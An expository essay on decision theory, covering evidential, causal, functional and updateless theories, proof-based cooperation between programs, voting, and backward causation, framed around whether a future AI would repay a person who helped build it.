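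FDT and EDT agree about the copies but can disagree in other cases. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with the smoking lesion, an imaginary condition that causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer, in a world where smoking itself is harmless. Under EDT, as philosophers usually state it, an agent shouldn't smoke, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. An FDT agent who enjoys smoking smokes, because the lesion doesn't run or predict her decision procedure and doesn't depend on what that procedure outputs. Some defenders of EDT reply that an agent who notices her craving already has the evidence, and smoking adds nothing to it.

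The second step has two difficulties. When the program considers keeping the money, it supposes that its procedure yields "keep". If the procedure actually yields "send", then its yielding "keep" is as impossible as 6288 + 1048 equaling 7337. A logical counterfactual is a claim about what would follow if a fixed computation had given a different output, and nobody has a satisfactory general theory of such claims. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that mathematicians reason comfortably from assumptions that may turn out to be contradictory, but this doesn't show how an agent should do it.

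The other difficulty is deciding where to draw the arrows. Where they go is obvious for exact copies. But when one agent has a blue hat and the other a red hat, the programs run the procedure on different inputs, and the diagram has to show how the two outputs are related. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, an agent chooses a whole policy that covers both inputs, such as "send, whichever hat you have". This doesn't help when two agents' procedures are merely similar. Yudkowsky and Soares have no method for discovering subjunctive dependence from observation, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. Some critics doubt that there are any facts about subjunctive dependence to discover, an objection discussed later.

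### Cooperation by proof

Programs that can read each other's code don't have to guess how similar they are. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) considers a prisoner's dilemma between two programs that have each received the other's source code. The simplest way for a program to cooperate safely is to cooperate only with an exact copy of itself. Moshe Tennenholtz studied such a program in 2004, and Critch calls it IsMeBot. Two IsMeBots cooperate, but if someone adds a comment to one program's code, they defect against each other, even though comments don't affect what a program does.

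FairBot is less strict. It checks every mathematical proof up to some maximum length, looking for one that its opponent will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. It cooperates with a program that always cooperates, as long as the maximum length is enough to include the short proof, and defects against a program that always defects, because no such proof exists. No opponent can exploit FairBot as long as its proof system proves only true statements.

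Two FairBots cooperate with each other if they have enough room to search for proofs. This outcome is much harder to predict, because each seems to wait for proof that the other will cooperate, so it looks as if both will find none and defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and all of them either guessed wrong or gave an invalid argument for the right answer.

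The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Suppose that a proof system can prove the statement "if *p* is provable, then *p* is true". Löb's theorem is that the system can then prove *p* itself. Let *p* be the claim that FairBot cooperates with FairBot, and for the moment ignore the limit on proof length. The argument runs as follows:

1. If there is a proof of *p*, FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes *p* true. Anyone can prove this by reading FairBot's code.
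2. A technique that goes back to Kurt Gödel allows us to write a sentence *S* that amounts to "if *S* is provable, then *p* is true".
3. Suppose that *S* is provable. Then the system can also prove that *S* is provable, by checking the proof. Putting this together with *S* gives a proof of *p*, and by step 1, *p* is true.
4. So if *S* is provable, *p* is true. But that is just what *S* amounts to, so we have now proved *S*.
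5. Since *S* is provable, *p* follows.

These steps can be written as a formal proof of *p*. Each FairBot finds such a proof and cooperates, without having to go first or assume that the other will cooperate.

Earlier work by Mihály Bárász and colleagues dealt with idealised agents that could search through proofs of any length, which no real computer can do. A real FairBot has to limit its search, and the proof it needs might be longer than the limit. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem that accounts for proof length. If the search allows proofs of up to *k* characters, the length of the proof FairBot needs grows only about as fast as the number of digits in *k*, given a proof system designed for easy checking. The proof therefore fits within the limit once *k* is large enough, although the theorem gives no figure for how large *k* must be.

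Critch also shows that the two programs can cooperate even if they have different authors and different search limits, provided that each cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will, and searches a little further when its opponent's code is longer. The comment that stopped IsMeBot from cooperating doesn't stop these programs.

Two FairBots could run in separate rooms and print their answers at the same moment, so that neither answer affects the other. Their cooperation still has an ordinary causal explanation, because each received a copy of the other's code beforehand. A FairBot benefits from being a program that cooperates because its opponent reads its copy of the FairBot's code before the FairBot works out its own answer.

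### What the agents need to know

None of these cases requires an agent to see what the other does, but they differ a good deal in what the agent must know beforehand.

| Basis for cooperating | What each agent must know about the other |
|---|---|
| Correlation | How much likelier the other is to cooperate if this agent does, given everything else it knows |
| ECL | The same for a large population, plus roughly what its members value, how common each set of values is and which compromise they would settle on |
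| FDT | Which of the other's choices depend on the output of this agent's procedure, and how |
| Proof | The other's source code, and that this is the code that will run |

Exact copies already have most of the knowledge they need about each other, because what a program knows about itself is also true of its copy. FairBots can be very different from each other, but they need complete access to each other's code, which computers can easily share and people can't. People mostly have to rely on correlation, and on rough guesses about how similarly others think. Coordination is even harder when one of the agents hasn't been built yet.

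### Is voting an example?

The forum post *Humans do acausal coordination all the time* argues that people already coordinate in this way, which would make the idea less exotic than it sounds. One vote is very unlikely to decide an election, so voting can look like a waste of time. People often reply that democracy would collapse if everyone thought like that. The post interprets this reply as superrationality. On this reading, a voter thinks that people who share her views are also about as willing to vote as she is, and therefore she should vote so that they all do. The post explains recycling similarly, and even describes dieting as coordination between a person's present and future selves.

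Several commenters rejected this. One argued that people who say "if everyone thought like that" are making a vague appeal to loyalty and would vote anyway. Another compared most voters to rocks with the word "Vote" painted on them. A third pointed out that governments publish turnout figures, so a vote sends future voters a signal through ordinary causation. The author answered that nobody publishes how much each household recycles, that one vote hardly changes a turnout figure, and that people would probably vote just as much if officials kept the count secret until the polls closed. But a secret count would leave people's habits and sense of duty in place, so steady turnout wouldn't show whether they voted for those reasons or out of superrationality.

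CDT can also recommend voting. One vote has at best about a one-in-a-million chance of deciding a US presidential election. At that chance, if the better candidate's victory were worth an average of $100 to each of 300 million people, the vote would be worth $30,000 to the country. Someone who cares about other people could vote for that reason alone.

The author's own counterexample, paying extra tax, weakens the case for acausal coordination. Almost nobody volunteers to pay extra, even among people who want everyone's taxes raised, including their own. The author suggests that too few people volunteer for anyone to feel that her choice is linked to theirs. But by Hofstadter's reasoning, the current number of volunteers shouldn't matter, because everyone holding back for the same reason could start paying together. A commenter's simpler explanation, that voting is normal and paying extra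 tax isn't, fits both cases.

Whether correlation gives voters a good reason to vote is a separate question from what actually motivates them. Suppose 100,000 people think roughly as one voter does, and deciding to vote raises her estimate of the chance that each of them votes by one percentage point. She should then expect 1,000 extra votes besides her own. But if half of those people support the other party, the extra votes cancel out, leaving only her own. Correlation helps her side only if her decision is stronger evidence that her allies will vote than that her opponents will.

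In *Newcomb's Paradox of Voting*, Shevlin imagines a voter whom pollsters have identified as a bellwether, because her turnout coincides with her side's victory 99% of the time. EDT gives her a strong reason to vote. An FDT agent would first ask why her turnout predicts the result. If thousands of supporters are weighing the same considerations in the same way, the output of her decision procedure bears on what they do. If she and they merely respond alike to bad weather, her turnout is only a symptom, like smoking in the lesion case.

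A few people seem to have changed their minds because of such arguments. In *The strange philosophy that convinced me to vote*, a forum post from 2026, a Swede who had never voted in a parliamentary election explains why he now will. He used to say that democracy was safe because almost nobody thought as he did. Then he came to believe that an infinite universe would contain whole civilisations of people who think exactly as he does, where nobody votes if he doesn't. A commenter on *ECL potential objections and FAQ* similarly argues that a vote unlikely to matter in one election becomes reasonably likely to matter somewhere when many correlated agents cast it. The Swede's case fits the post's description of acausal coordination because reasoning about correlation changed his decision, unlike people who have voted all their lives without thinking about it.

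## What changes when one of the agents has not been built yet?

Two copies of a program have equal information about each other, and it doesn't matter which one chooses first. The relationship between Mira and the AI she might help build is much less symmetrical.

Mira can affect the AI through ordinary causes. She can write some of its code, pick some of the text it learns from, or fund people who do. Even an article might have an effect, since Tice and colleagues found that stories about well-behaved AIs made their models behave better. The AI can't do anything to Mira tonight. It can matter to her decision only through her prediction of it, and she will act on that prediction years before anyone switches the AI on.

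The AI doesn't need to predict Mira. If the project keeps records, the AI can look up whether she helped. So Mira, the weaker reasoner, has to do all the predicting. The main obstacle to repayment is that the AI already knows what she did when it chooses whether to repay her.

### The rescue comes first

The hitchhiker in the desert is in the AI's position. The driver rescues her first, and she decides whether to pay once she is safe in the city. *Parfit's Hitchhiker* explains how her decision in the city can matter in the desert. The way she reasons determines both whether she will pay and what she expects of herself when the driver asks, and she can't hide that expectation from someone who reads faces well. The driver doesn't have to be an expert. If he rescues 55% of the people who would pay and 45% of those who wouldn't, being someone who would pay raises her chance of survival by ten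 percentage points. If her life is worth $1,000,000 to her, that increase is worth $100,000, far more than the $1,000 he asks for.

In the city, a CDT agent has nothing to gain by paying, and an EDT agent won't pay either. In the desert, learning that she was going to pay would have been excellent news for the EDT agent, because it would have made a rescue likely. Once she is certain of the rescue, the same news can't make it any likelier. An AI that finds Mira's name in the records is in the same position under either theory, because it is certain that she helped, whatever it does next.

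An EDT AI that hadn't checked the records could reason differently, because its willingness to repay would be evidence that somebody had helped it. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that EDT agents will sometimes pay for a blindfold. Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts $1 million in the second only for people who would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. An EDT agent would pay not to look, because she knows she would take both boxes if she saw the million, so the predictor will have left the second box empty.

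Keeping the records closed may not stop the AI from knowing whether Mira helped. Pruss (2025) argues in *An instability in Newcomb one-boxing* that someone who knows she has the character of a one-boxer can infer that the money is in the opaque box, and then has an obvious reason to take both boxes. Similarly, if Mira were a good predictor, an AI that knew it had this kind of character could infer, without opening the records, that she had helped.

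The hitchhiker can also bind herself before the driver decides, whereas the AI can't bind itself before Mira decides because it doesn't exist yet. In *Can you control the past?*, Carlsmith imagines the hitchhiker rigging up a bomb that will blow off her arm in the city unless she pays. A CDT agent would do this in the desert because it would cause the driver to take her along. Yudkowsky and Soares note that CDT advises an agent to give up CDT for future dilemmas of this kind but to keep using it in any already under way. On its first day, a CDT AI might therefore rewrite itself to repay anyone who makes a prediction about it from then on, but it would not repay Mira, who made her prediction twenty years earlier.

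A CDT AI that needs more help could still have an ordinary reason to repay her, since rewarding past helpers may attract new ones, much as a company pays its debts so that it can borrow again. The AI loses that reason once it no longer needs anyone's help.

### Wei Dai's updateless decision theory

An agent is updateless if it keeps to the policy that was best before it learned its present situation. Wei Dai described such an agent in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a forum post that *Timeline of decision theory* dates to 13 August 2009. The name "updateless decision theory" came later.

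Dai asks the reader to take the place of an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm has its own source code, *S*, and a string of data, *X*, which contains all its memories and everything it has sensed. It must choose an output, *Y*. Any program that runs *S* on *X* will receive *Y*, so the choice has consequences for all such programs. The same is true of programs that don't run *S* but are logically connected to it, such as a differently written program that always gives the same answer. Dai then treats the physical universe as one more program, with *S* running somewhere inside it.

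The algorithm works as follows:

1. Its programmers give it a list of programs, each of them a way the world might be, and a utility function that scores how those programs run.
2. When it receives *X*, it takes each possible output in turn and estimates how the programs would run if *S* returned that output on *X*.
3. It returns the output with the highest expected utility.

An ordinary reasoner who learned *X* would rule out some of the worlds on the list and raise the probability of the rest. Dai's algorithm doesn't update these probabilities. A world is irrelevant to its choice only if the output on *X* makes no difference there. If someone in a world is predicting what *S* would do on *X*, that world still affects the choice, even if *X* shows the AI that it is in a different one.

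Dai's first example is counterfactual mugging, a puzzle Vladimir Nesov introduced in March 2009. Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the AI for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives the AI $10,000 only if Omega predicts that the AI would have paid on heads. In Dai's version, the AI starts with $100. If Omega predicts perfectly, an AI that pays ends up with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. An AI that refuses ends up with $100 either way. An AI running Dai's algorithm therefore pays even when it can see that the coin has landed heads and that it will get nothing back. According to the wiki article *Updateless Decision Theory*, CDT and EDT agents refuse at this point, although they would have seen the value of agreeing if Omega had asked them before the toss.

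We can write Mira's case in the same style. This program is only an illustration and does not come from Dai's post:

```
balance = 0
if forecast(S, "Mira helped") == "repay":
    balance += 100
    if S("Mira helped") == "repay":
        balance -= 10
```

Here "forecast" stands for Mira's attempt to work out what the AI will do when it finds that she helped. If she expects repayment, she helps, and the AI gains 100. It then chooses whether to spend 10 on repaying her. By the time it chooses, only the last two lines remain to run, and a CDT agent considers only those. An agent using Dai's algorithm also considers the second line, because Mira's forecast may be logically connected to what *S* returns.

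It is hard to know how strong that connection is. Dai gives his algorithm a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that somehow supplies the probabilities, and he describes handling mathematical uncertainty as an open problem. An FDT agent also needs to estimate the strength of the connection.

Dai's original algorithm chooses an output only for the input it has received. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) formally states a later version. Before reading any input, this version calculates the expected utility of every possible policy, meaning a mapping from inputs to outputs, and picks the best. It then looks up that policy's output for the input it receives. Mira's AI needs a policy that rewards only those who helped, because if it rewarded everybody, she would have no reason to help.

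### When repaying is the better policy

A simple model makes it easier to see how good Mira's forecasts would have to be. It is purely illustrative, and the numbers are invented. Suppose that she helps if she predicts repayment and otherwise stays at home. Her help is worth *V* to the AI, and repaying her costs it *R*. She predicts repayment with probability *p* if the AI's policy is to repay, and with probability *q* if it isn't. A policy of repaying is then worth *p*(*V* − *R*) to the AI, and a policy of refusing is worth *qV*. Repaying is better when

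*p*(*V* − *R*) > *qV*.

Let *V* be 100, *R* be 10 and *p* be 0.6.

| | Value of repaying | Value of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| *q* = 0.5 | 54 | 50 |
| *q* = 0.55 | 54 | 55 |

The cut-off is at *q* = 0.54, so an updateless AI that repays when Mira trusts refusers half the time will stop repaying if she trusts them slightly more often.

Dividing both sides by *pV* gives *q*/*p* < 1 − *R*/*V*, so what matters is how often she trusts refusers relative to repayers. If *R* is a tenth of *V*, she has to trust refusers less than 90% as often as repayers. A very suspicious Mira, who predicts repayment from 6% of repayers and 5% of refusers, passes this test, as the first Mira does. A Mira who trusts every AI fails it, because the AI gets her help whether or not it repays. If her only evidence is a few articles that would have been the same whatever the AI was going to do, then *p* equals *q* and the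 AI has no reason to give any reward.

The driver in the hitchhiker case easily passes this test. If he identifies both payers and refusers correctly 99% of the time, being a payer is worth 0.99 × $999,000, or $989,010, on average, while being a refuser is worth $10,000.

The AI needs help to exist, but Mira is one contributor among many, so *V* depends on how much her help raises its chance of existing. If existing is worth 1,000,000 by the AI's own goals and her help raises that chance by a hundredth of a percentage point, her help is worth 100. If the project would have succeeded just as well without her, her help is worth nothing, and the AI has no reason to reward her, however accurate her forecast was. The AI could make its own condition easier to meet by offering a smaller reward, but that would give Mira less reason to help.

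### Mira's half of the bargain

Suppose that before forecasting, Mira thinks the AI is as likely to be a repayer as a refuser. If *p* is 0.6 and *q* is 0.5, she would predict repayment for 60 out of 100 repayers and 50 out of 100 refusers. When she predicts repayment, she is therefore right 60 times out of 110, or 54.5% of the time.

Suppose helping makes her worse off by 5 and repayment makes her better off by 20. If the AI is certain to exist, her expected reward is 10.9, so she should help. If there is only a 20% chance that it will exist, her expected reward falls to 2.2, so she should not help. She breaks even when the chance is about 46%.

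With these numbers, the two halves of the model also conflict. The AI's calculation assumed that Mira helps only when she predicts repayment, but her forecast is too weak to justify that. When she predicts refusal, she is wrong 40 times out of 90, so if the AI is sure to exist, helping still brings her an expected 8.9 at a cost of 5. She should then help whatever she predicts, which means the AI gets her help whether or not it is a repayer and has no reason to be one. If she can work this out too, she should stop thinking that repayers and refusers are equally likely.

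With these numbers, her forecast affects whether she should help only if the AI's chance of existing is between about 46% and 56%. Below that range she should never help, and above it she should always help. Better forecasts would widen the range. If *p* were 0.9 and *q* were 0.1, her forecast would matter at any chance of existence above 28%. How well people can predict such a system is an empirical question, and replacing the reward with a threat would raise other problems.

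### The AI already knows that it exists

The AI knows that Mira helped it and that it exists. If part of the reason to repay her is that AIs that would refuse are less likely to exist, the AI seems to be repaying her to avoid not existing, even though it already knows that it exists.

The forum post *You're in Newcomb's Box* isolates this difficulty. Omega offers you two boxes that each contain $100, and you may take both or only Box B. He then tells you that you were made by a god called Prometheus, who considered many possible human embryos and created only those he expected to take Box B alone. One argument for taking both boxes is that an embryo can't choose anything, so anyone able to think about the problem has already been created. An argument for taking one is that people who would take both mostly never come into existence. But we can't observe the people Prometheus decided not to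 make, whereas in Newcomb's problem we can watch two-boxers go home with $1,000.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* that an agent should ignore possibilities it can already rule out. He describes a man who could escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 but refuses because people who refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz objects that the man is already being blackmailed, so not being blackmailed "isn't on the table". In another example, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, and believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. FDT therefore tells him to have children, though he already exists and could enjoy his life without them. An AI that repaid Mira for its existence would make a similar sacrifice.

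Defenders of FDT can reply that the AI is wrong to think it could exist and refuse. If Mira's forecasts were perfect and the project depended on her, no refuser would ever exist, so keeping the money was never a real option. This reply is much weaker when her forecasts are poor. With *q* at 0.5, she helps half of all refusers, so a refuser can find her name in the records without contradiction. The case for repaying her then rests on the policy's average result, which is 54 for repayers and 50 for refusers.

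Carlsmith suspects that much of this dispute is about the word "rational". Nearly everyone agrees that it is better to be the type of person who pays the driver, but they disagree about whether to call the payment itself rational. Mira doesn't have to resolve that disagreement, because she only needs to know what the AI will do.

Mira would also need to know which policy an updateless AI considers best, which depends on how much of its knowledge it ignores when it judges policies. Carlsmith asks how far back such an agent should go, whether to its childhood or to before it was born. For the hitchhiker, the obvious answer is the desert. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, another forum post, treats such choices as "cooperating with your past self". This description fits the hitchhiker well but the AI badly, because the AI did not exist when Mira made her decision. The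 AI has to imagine a point of view it never had, from which it knows about Mira's forecast but doesn't know whether anyone will build the AI.

The AI's conclusion depends on what else it knows from that standpoint. If it sets aside everything about how the project went, Mira's help may be worth 100, and it repays her. But if it remembers that ten other volunteers were waiting to take her place, her help is worth nothing, and it refuses. In Dai's design, the programmers settle this when they list the possible worlds and assign each one a weight, so Mira would have to predict what they will write.

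A comment under Dai's post proposes that the AI decide from a point of view somebody actually had, that of its creator. For each input, the AI would work out and produce the output its creator would have chosen, given unlimited time to draw up a complete table. Another commenter called this "pass the buck" decision theory. It handles counterfactual mugging correctly, because the creator would have wanted the AI to pay. It may be less useful to Mira, since the project's leaders could want her to spend her evenings on the project and also want their AI to keep its money.

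Our sense that the AI ought to repay her may have little to do with decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares show that paying the driver is equivalent to leaving $1,000 behind when both boxes are transparent and full, yet many people would pay the driver and take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the driver's case feels different partly because refusing to pay would betray someone who saved your life. Carlsmith tries to remove that feeling by replacing the driver with a mean, unconscious AI that wants the money burned in the street.

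To design a successful agent for a world like ours, Schwarz would build a CDT agent that cares what happens to others. An AI that cared enough about Mira would reward her under CDT because the reward would do her good, and it wouldn't have to imagine that it might never have existed. But an AI that cared about everyone equally would have no particular reason to favour the people who helped, so it would need something closer to gratitude.

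Whether the AI would reciprocate out of gratitude or as an updateless policy, it must still have that disposition when the time comes. Before then, its developers may retrain it, or it may rewrite itself. *Understanding Trust* (2025) sketches mathematical conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility, including several updateless kinds, keep their properties over time. Mira could rely on such a result only if she knew that the finished AI would meet the conditions, and tonight she doesn't have its design.

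## Does this kind of dependence need backward causation?

An updateless AI might repay Mira for help she gave twenty years earlier. On a materialist view, Mira's forecast and the AI's choice can match because something in the past shaped both, so the payment doesn't need to reach back in time to secure her help.

### Two effects of one cause

Suppose a newspaper prints the same front page in Glasgow and Bristol. A reader in Glasgow knows the Bristol headline as soon as she sees her own copy, though nothing has passed between the two cities that morning. An editor chose the headline the night before and sent it to both printers.

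The two copied programs match because they have a common cause. Whoever copied them gave both the same code and starting state. In Newcomb's problem, the common cause is the agent's character as it was yesterday. The predictor studied her and used what it learned to decide whether to fill the box, and her character then led her to choose as she did.

In Mira's case, the common cause would have to be something that exists tonight and affects what the AI will do, such as the developers' plan for training it. The plan shapes the AI and therefore its choice about payment. If Mira has read and understood the plan, it also shapes her forecast. Both causal chains run forward in time. But if the developers won't settle the relevant details until next year, and nothing tonight makes one decision more likely than another, any match between her forecast and the AI's choice is luck.

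A common cause also limits what someone can learn from the choice. In the earlier model, Mira expects payment from 60% of repayers and 50% of refusers. Suppose that half of all plans produce repayers. Someone who hasn't seen the plan should put the chance that she expected payment at 55%, and raise it to 60% on learning that the AI pays. Someone who has read the plan and knows that it produces a repayer already puts the chance at 60%, and learns nothing more about Mira from the payment. Philosophers say that the common cause "screens off" one effect from the other.

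The AI may not be able to work out its own choice in this way before making it. Ismael's *The Open Universe* gives the example of a computer that answers factual questions. If someone asks it whether the answer it is about to display is "no", it can't answer truthfully, although any other computer could. The difficulty arises because the question is about the answer itself, not because the computer lacks information. Similarly, an agent who learns of a forecast of her own choice can respond by doing the opposite. She may therefore not know what she will choose even when a well-informed observer has already worked it out.

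Two systems can match even without a particular event in their common past. Leslie (1991) imagines a double in another half of the universe who would throw a stone whenever he did. If both halves obey the same deterministic laws, and the two men start in the same state and see the same things, they will act alike even if nobody copied one from the other. No signal passes between them in either direction. The term "common cause" then applies only loosely, to two similar arrangements of matter obeying the same laws.

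### Choice in a mechanical world

*Good and Real* (Drescher, 2006) gives the fullest account of such cases in mechanical terms. It tries to reconcile a purely mechanical universe with our sense that we are conscious and make real choices, and it sketches computational models of consciousness and choice. A review of the book quotes Drescher's comparison between making a choice and the spinning of a motor. Both are mechanical processes that really take place, even if their outcomes were settled beforehand.

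In the talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, Drescher (2009) illustrated this with a simulated world whose program fixes everything that will ever happen there. One creature can go right, where there is fruit, or left, over a cliff. It works out what would happen if it went each way, compares the results and goes right. For Drescher, choosing consists of that computation. Saying the creature didn't really choose because the program had already fixed the result is like saying a calculator didn't really add because the sum was already fixed. A fatalist creature that saw no point in comparing the two directions would get less fruit.

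The creature has to consider going left, even though it never goes left. Drescher calls the relation it relies on "would be-if", and argues that this relation can also connect an act to something earlier. His example assumes a deterministic universe, where a past state is a "hand-up state" if the laws of physics lead from it to his right hand being raised a billion years later. If he wants the universe to have been in a hand-up state a billion years ago, he only has to raise his right hand now.

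He says explicitly that this neither changes the past nor causes anything in it. He means that he can't reasonably raise his hand without expecting the past to have been of the matching kind. He thinks people who take both of Newcomb's boxes make the fatalist's mistake of ignoring what would be the case if they took one box, merely because they can't alter it.

Drescher admits that he offers persuasive examples rather than a theory of "would be-if". This gap matters because a causal decision theorist can accept everything in the hand example except the claim that it gives someone a reason to raise the hand. Only a whim is at stake, so the example can't show whether rejecting that claim is a mistake.

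### Changing the past and controlling it

In *Can you control the past?*, Carlsmith makes a bolder claim that rests on compatibilism, the view that a choice can be free even if the past and the laws of nature determine it. He returns to the copied programs, supposing that someone copies the program on Monday and both copies choose on Friday whether to send the money.

1. The program's state on Monday, together with the rules by which it runs, allows only one choice on Friday.
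2. The program is nevertheless free on Friday to send the money or keep it, as compatibilists hold.
3. If it sends, it will always have been true that Monday's state leads to sending. If it keeps the money, it will always have been true that Monday's state leads to keeping.
4. So by choosing freely on Friday, the program also chooses, in some sense, which of these was true on Monday.

A well-known argument against free will starts from the claim that nobody can choose the past and concludes that nobody in a deterministic world can choose anything. Carlsmith instead keeps free choice and gives up the claim about the past. He suggests a check that the program can do after choosing. It can find an old copy that somebody locked away on Monday, run it with the same inputs, and see it make the same choice.

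Carlsmith distinguishes controlling the past in this sense from changing it. A refrigerator can change by holding milk at one time and juice at another, but the events of Monday can't first be one way and later another, and neither can the events of Friday. In a deterministic world, he says, we can change neither the past nor the future, yet we still make decisions about the future.

The comparison is fair, but the two cases differ in practice. Someone can keep a plant alive by choosing to water it, and she can vary the amount and watch what happens. The program can't adjust Monday's state this way by choosing on Friday. Its choice settles only whether Monday's state was of the kind that leads to that choice. For example, it can't bring about rain on Monday unless its choice somehow reflected whether it had rained. "Control" is a strong word for this, and a causal decision theorist may prefer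 to say that the program finds out on Friday what Monday's state was like.

### Ahmed's bet

The philosopher Arif Ahmed posed the question as a bet in an example known as "Betting on the Past". In the version Kment discusses in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, a woman must either raise her arm or keep it down. She is certain that the laws of nature are deterministic and that she has no causal influence on them or on the past. Either choice is a bet on *P*, the claim that yesterday's state of the universe and the laws together made it inevitable that she would keep her arm down.

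| | *P* is true | *P* is false |
|---|---|---|
| She raises her arm | Wins $10 | Loses $1 |
| She keeps it down | Wins $1 | Loses $10 |

If she raises her arm, the past can't have made it inevitable that she would keep it down, so she loses $1. If she keeps it down, *P* is true and she wins $1. She knows that the other two outcomes are impossible.

Under CDT, she should nevertheless raise her arm. *P* is about yesterday, so she uses the same probability *x* for it when she evaluates each act. Raising her arm is worth 10*x* − (1 − *x*), or 11*x* − 1 dollars. Keeping it down is worth *x* − 10(1 − *x*), or 11*x* − 10 dollars. Raising it is worth $9 more whatever *x* is, so following CDT means choosing a certain loss of $1 over a certain gain of $1.

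The calculation goes wrong because of how causal theorists usually understand "if". On David Lewis's account, we work out what would have happened if she had acted differently by imagining a world that matches ours until shortly before the act, then departs from it through a small "miracle", a minor violation of our laws. In such a world she could raise her arm while yesterday's facts remained in her favor, but she is certain that no miracle will happen.

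The example is harder for CDT than Newcomb's problem because it has no predictor rewarding irrational people. It also works without a copy of the agent, but the agent must be certain or nearly certain that determinism is true, and few people are.

### What causal theorists say in reply

Lewis complained that EDT recommends "managing the news", or acting to get good news instead of good results. Someone who kept her arm down to make yesterday's facts favourable would seem to be doing that. Carlsmith replies that managing the news is often harmless, as when someone works hard to get the news that she has been promoted. It is also surprisingly hard to do when it would be foolish. A man who is 70% sure that his candidate lost yesterday's election can write "Victory" across the morning paper, but if he is rational he will still be 70% sure of the loss. By contrast, if the woman in Ahmed's bet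 keeps her arm down, she is right to expect the dollar, and she gets it.

James Joyce, a philosopher who defends CDT, takes a different view of a similar bet. As Kment explains, Joyce thinks that someone whose act is already determined isn't really facing a choice, so she should consider only what would happen if her act weren't determined. Kment tests this with a bet on determinism itself. Suppose a man is nearly certain that determinism is true. If it is, betting on it wins him $1,000,000 and betting against it loses him $1,000,000. If it is false, he gets nothing for betting on it and $1 for betting against it. By Joyce's reasoning, he should ignore the possibility that determinism is true, even though he is nearly certain of it, and bet against it, risking $1,000,000 to win $1.

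Alexander Sandgren and Timothy Williamson propose that an agent ignore any outcome that she is certain would require a violation of the laws of nature. This gives the right answer in Ahmed's bet, because it removes the two impossible outcomes. Kment's counterexample adds a coin tossed yesterday, with a 60% chance of tails. Raising her arm now wins $1 if *P* is true or the coin landed heads, and keeping it down wins $1 if *P* is true and the coin landed tails. She could win or lose whichever she does, so the proposal removes no outcomes and still favours raising her arm. But given what she knows, she has only a 40% chance of winning if she raises it and a 60% chance if she keeps it down.

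Kment's own theory keeps what he thinks is right in CDT. He argues that what matters is how good the outcome will be given all the facts that your decision doesn't causally affect, which isn't quite the same as the effects of your act. Suppose that you and Mary each have a button, and the first press today will improve the world. You know that Mary will press hers later whatever you do. Pressing yours first would cause the improvement, but you have no reason to do so, because the improvement will happen anyway. On Kment's view, an agent should hold fixed the facts that her decision doesn't causally affect and evaluate each act on the assumption that it is compatible with them.

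In Ahmed's bet, the laws and the past are among the fixed facts. The agent's raising her arm is compatible with them only if *P* is false, so she counts raising it as a loss of $1 and keeps it down. More generally, Kment's theory agrees with EDT when an agent is certain that the unaffected facts determine her act, and with CDT when she is certain that they don't. If she is unsure, it mixes the two according to how likely she thinks each case is.

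This has an odd consequence for Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor is 99% accurate and the agent thinks the opaque box is as likely to be full as empty. If she believes the past leaves even a one-in-ten-thousand chance of her choosing otherwise, one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. If she becomes certain that the past settles her choice, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. Kment replies that this jump is unsurprising, because what she should assume about the box when evaluating each act changes just as abruptly. Even so, it is strange that ruling out a one-in-ten-thousand chance should change the values so much.

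It would be even stranger for an AI deciding whether to repay Mira. If the AI hadn't looked at the records, its decision could depend on whether the laws of physics are deterministic, which physicists haven't settled. If it had looked, Mira's help would be one of the facts its decision doesn't affect, and the AI would normally keep its money.

### Causing what nobody recorded

Both sides so far agree that the choice doesn't cause anything in the past, but some philosophers think a little backward causation follows from ordinary physics anyway. David Albert, a philosopher of physics, explains the direction of causation by the fact that the present contains records of the past, such as footprints and memories, but none of the future. *Backward Causation: Harder Than It Looks* (Stradis 2022) reconstructs his account.

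To find out whether one event caused another, we first check that both happened. Then we imagine a present without the supposed cause but otherwise as close as possible to the actual one. From that present, we calculate what probably came before or will come after, using the laws of physics and the assumption that the universe began with very low entropy. If the other event is then improbable, the first event caused it. For example, Mira's typing this morning didn't cause last night's rain. In a present where she didn't type, the streets are still wet and people still remember the rain, so it still rained.

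This protection fails for a past event that left no records. Suppose that Atlantis existed but left no trace, and that a man has just kept his fingers still. The nearest present in which he clicked them instead also has no trace of Atlantis, and a present like that probably had no Atlantis in its past. So if he had clicked his fingers, Atlantis probably wouldn't have existed. By Albert's test, keeping his fingers still caused Atlantis to exist. Albert accepts this and points out that nobody could notice, because without any trace we have no reason to believe in Atlantis.

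Stradis sees a worse problem in small events. Cities leave ruins, but a carp that splashed in the Yangtze during the Tang dynasty seems to have left no trace. If countless small events have left no trace, then almost everything we do causes a great many of those past events. He answers that the records never vanish. The splash makes a wave, the wave startles a dragonfly, a frog eats the dragonfly, and so on. Each later trace is harder to recognise and less reliable, but the traces multiply, and together they still make the splash highly probable. Clicking one's fingers would leave nearly all of these traces in place. Stradis assumes without proof that an event usually leaves several traces to begin with, and he grants that a speck of dust falling on Mars might not.

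The same reply deals with a case in which someone seems to control the past knowingly. A pianist can't remember whether she has played a melody once or twice, but she always plays the piece correctly, which means playing one ending after the first time and another after the second. If her choice of ending were the only record of what she had played, Albert's test would count the choice as a cause of how many times she had played the melody. But her brain, the air in the room and the light that left the window also hold traces of what she played. To change what happened earlier, we would have to change all of those traces too.

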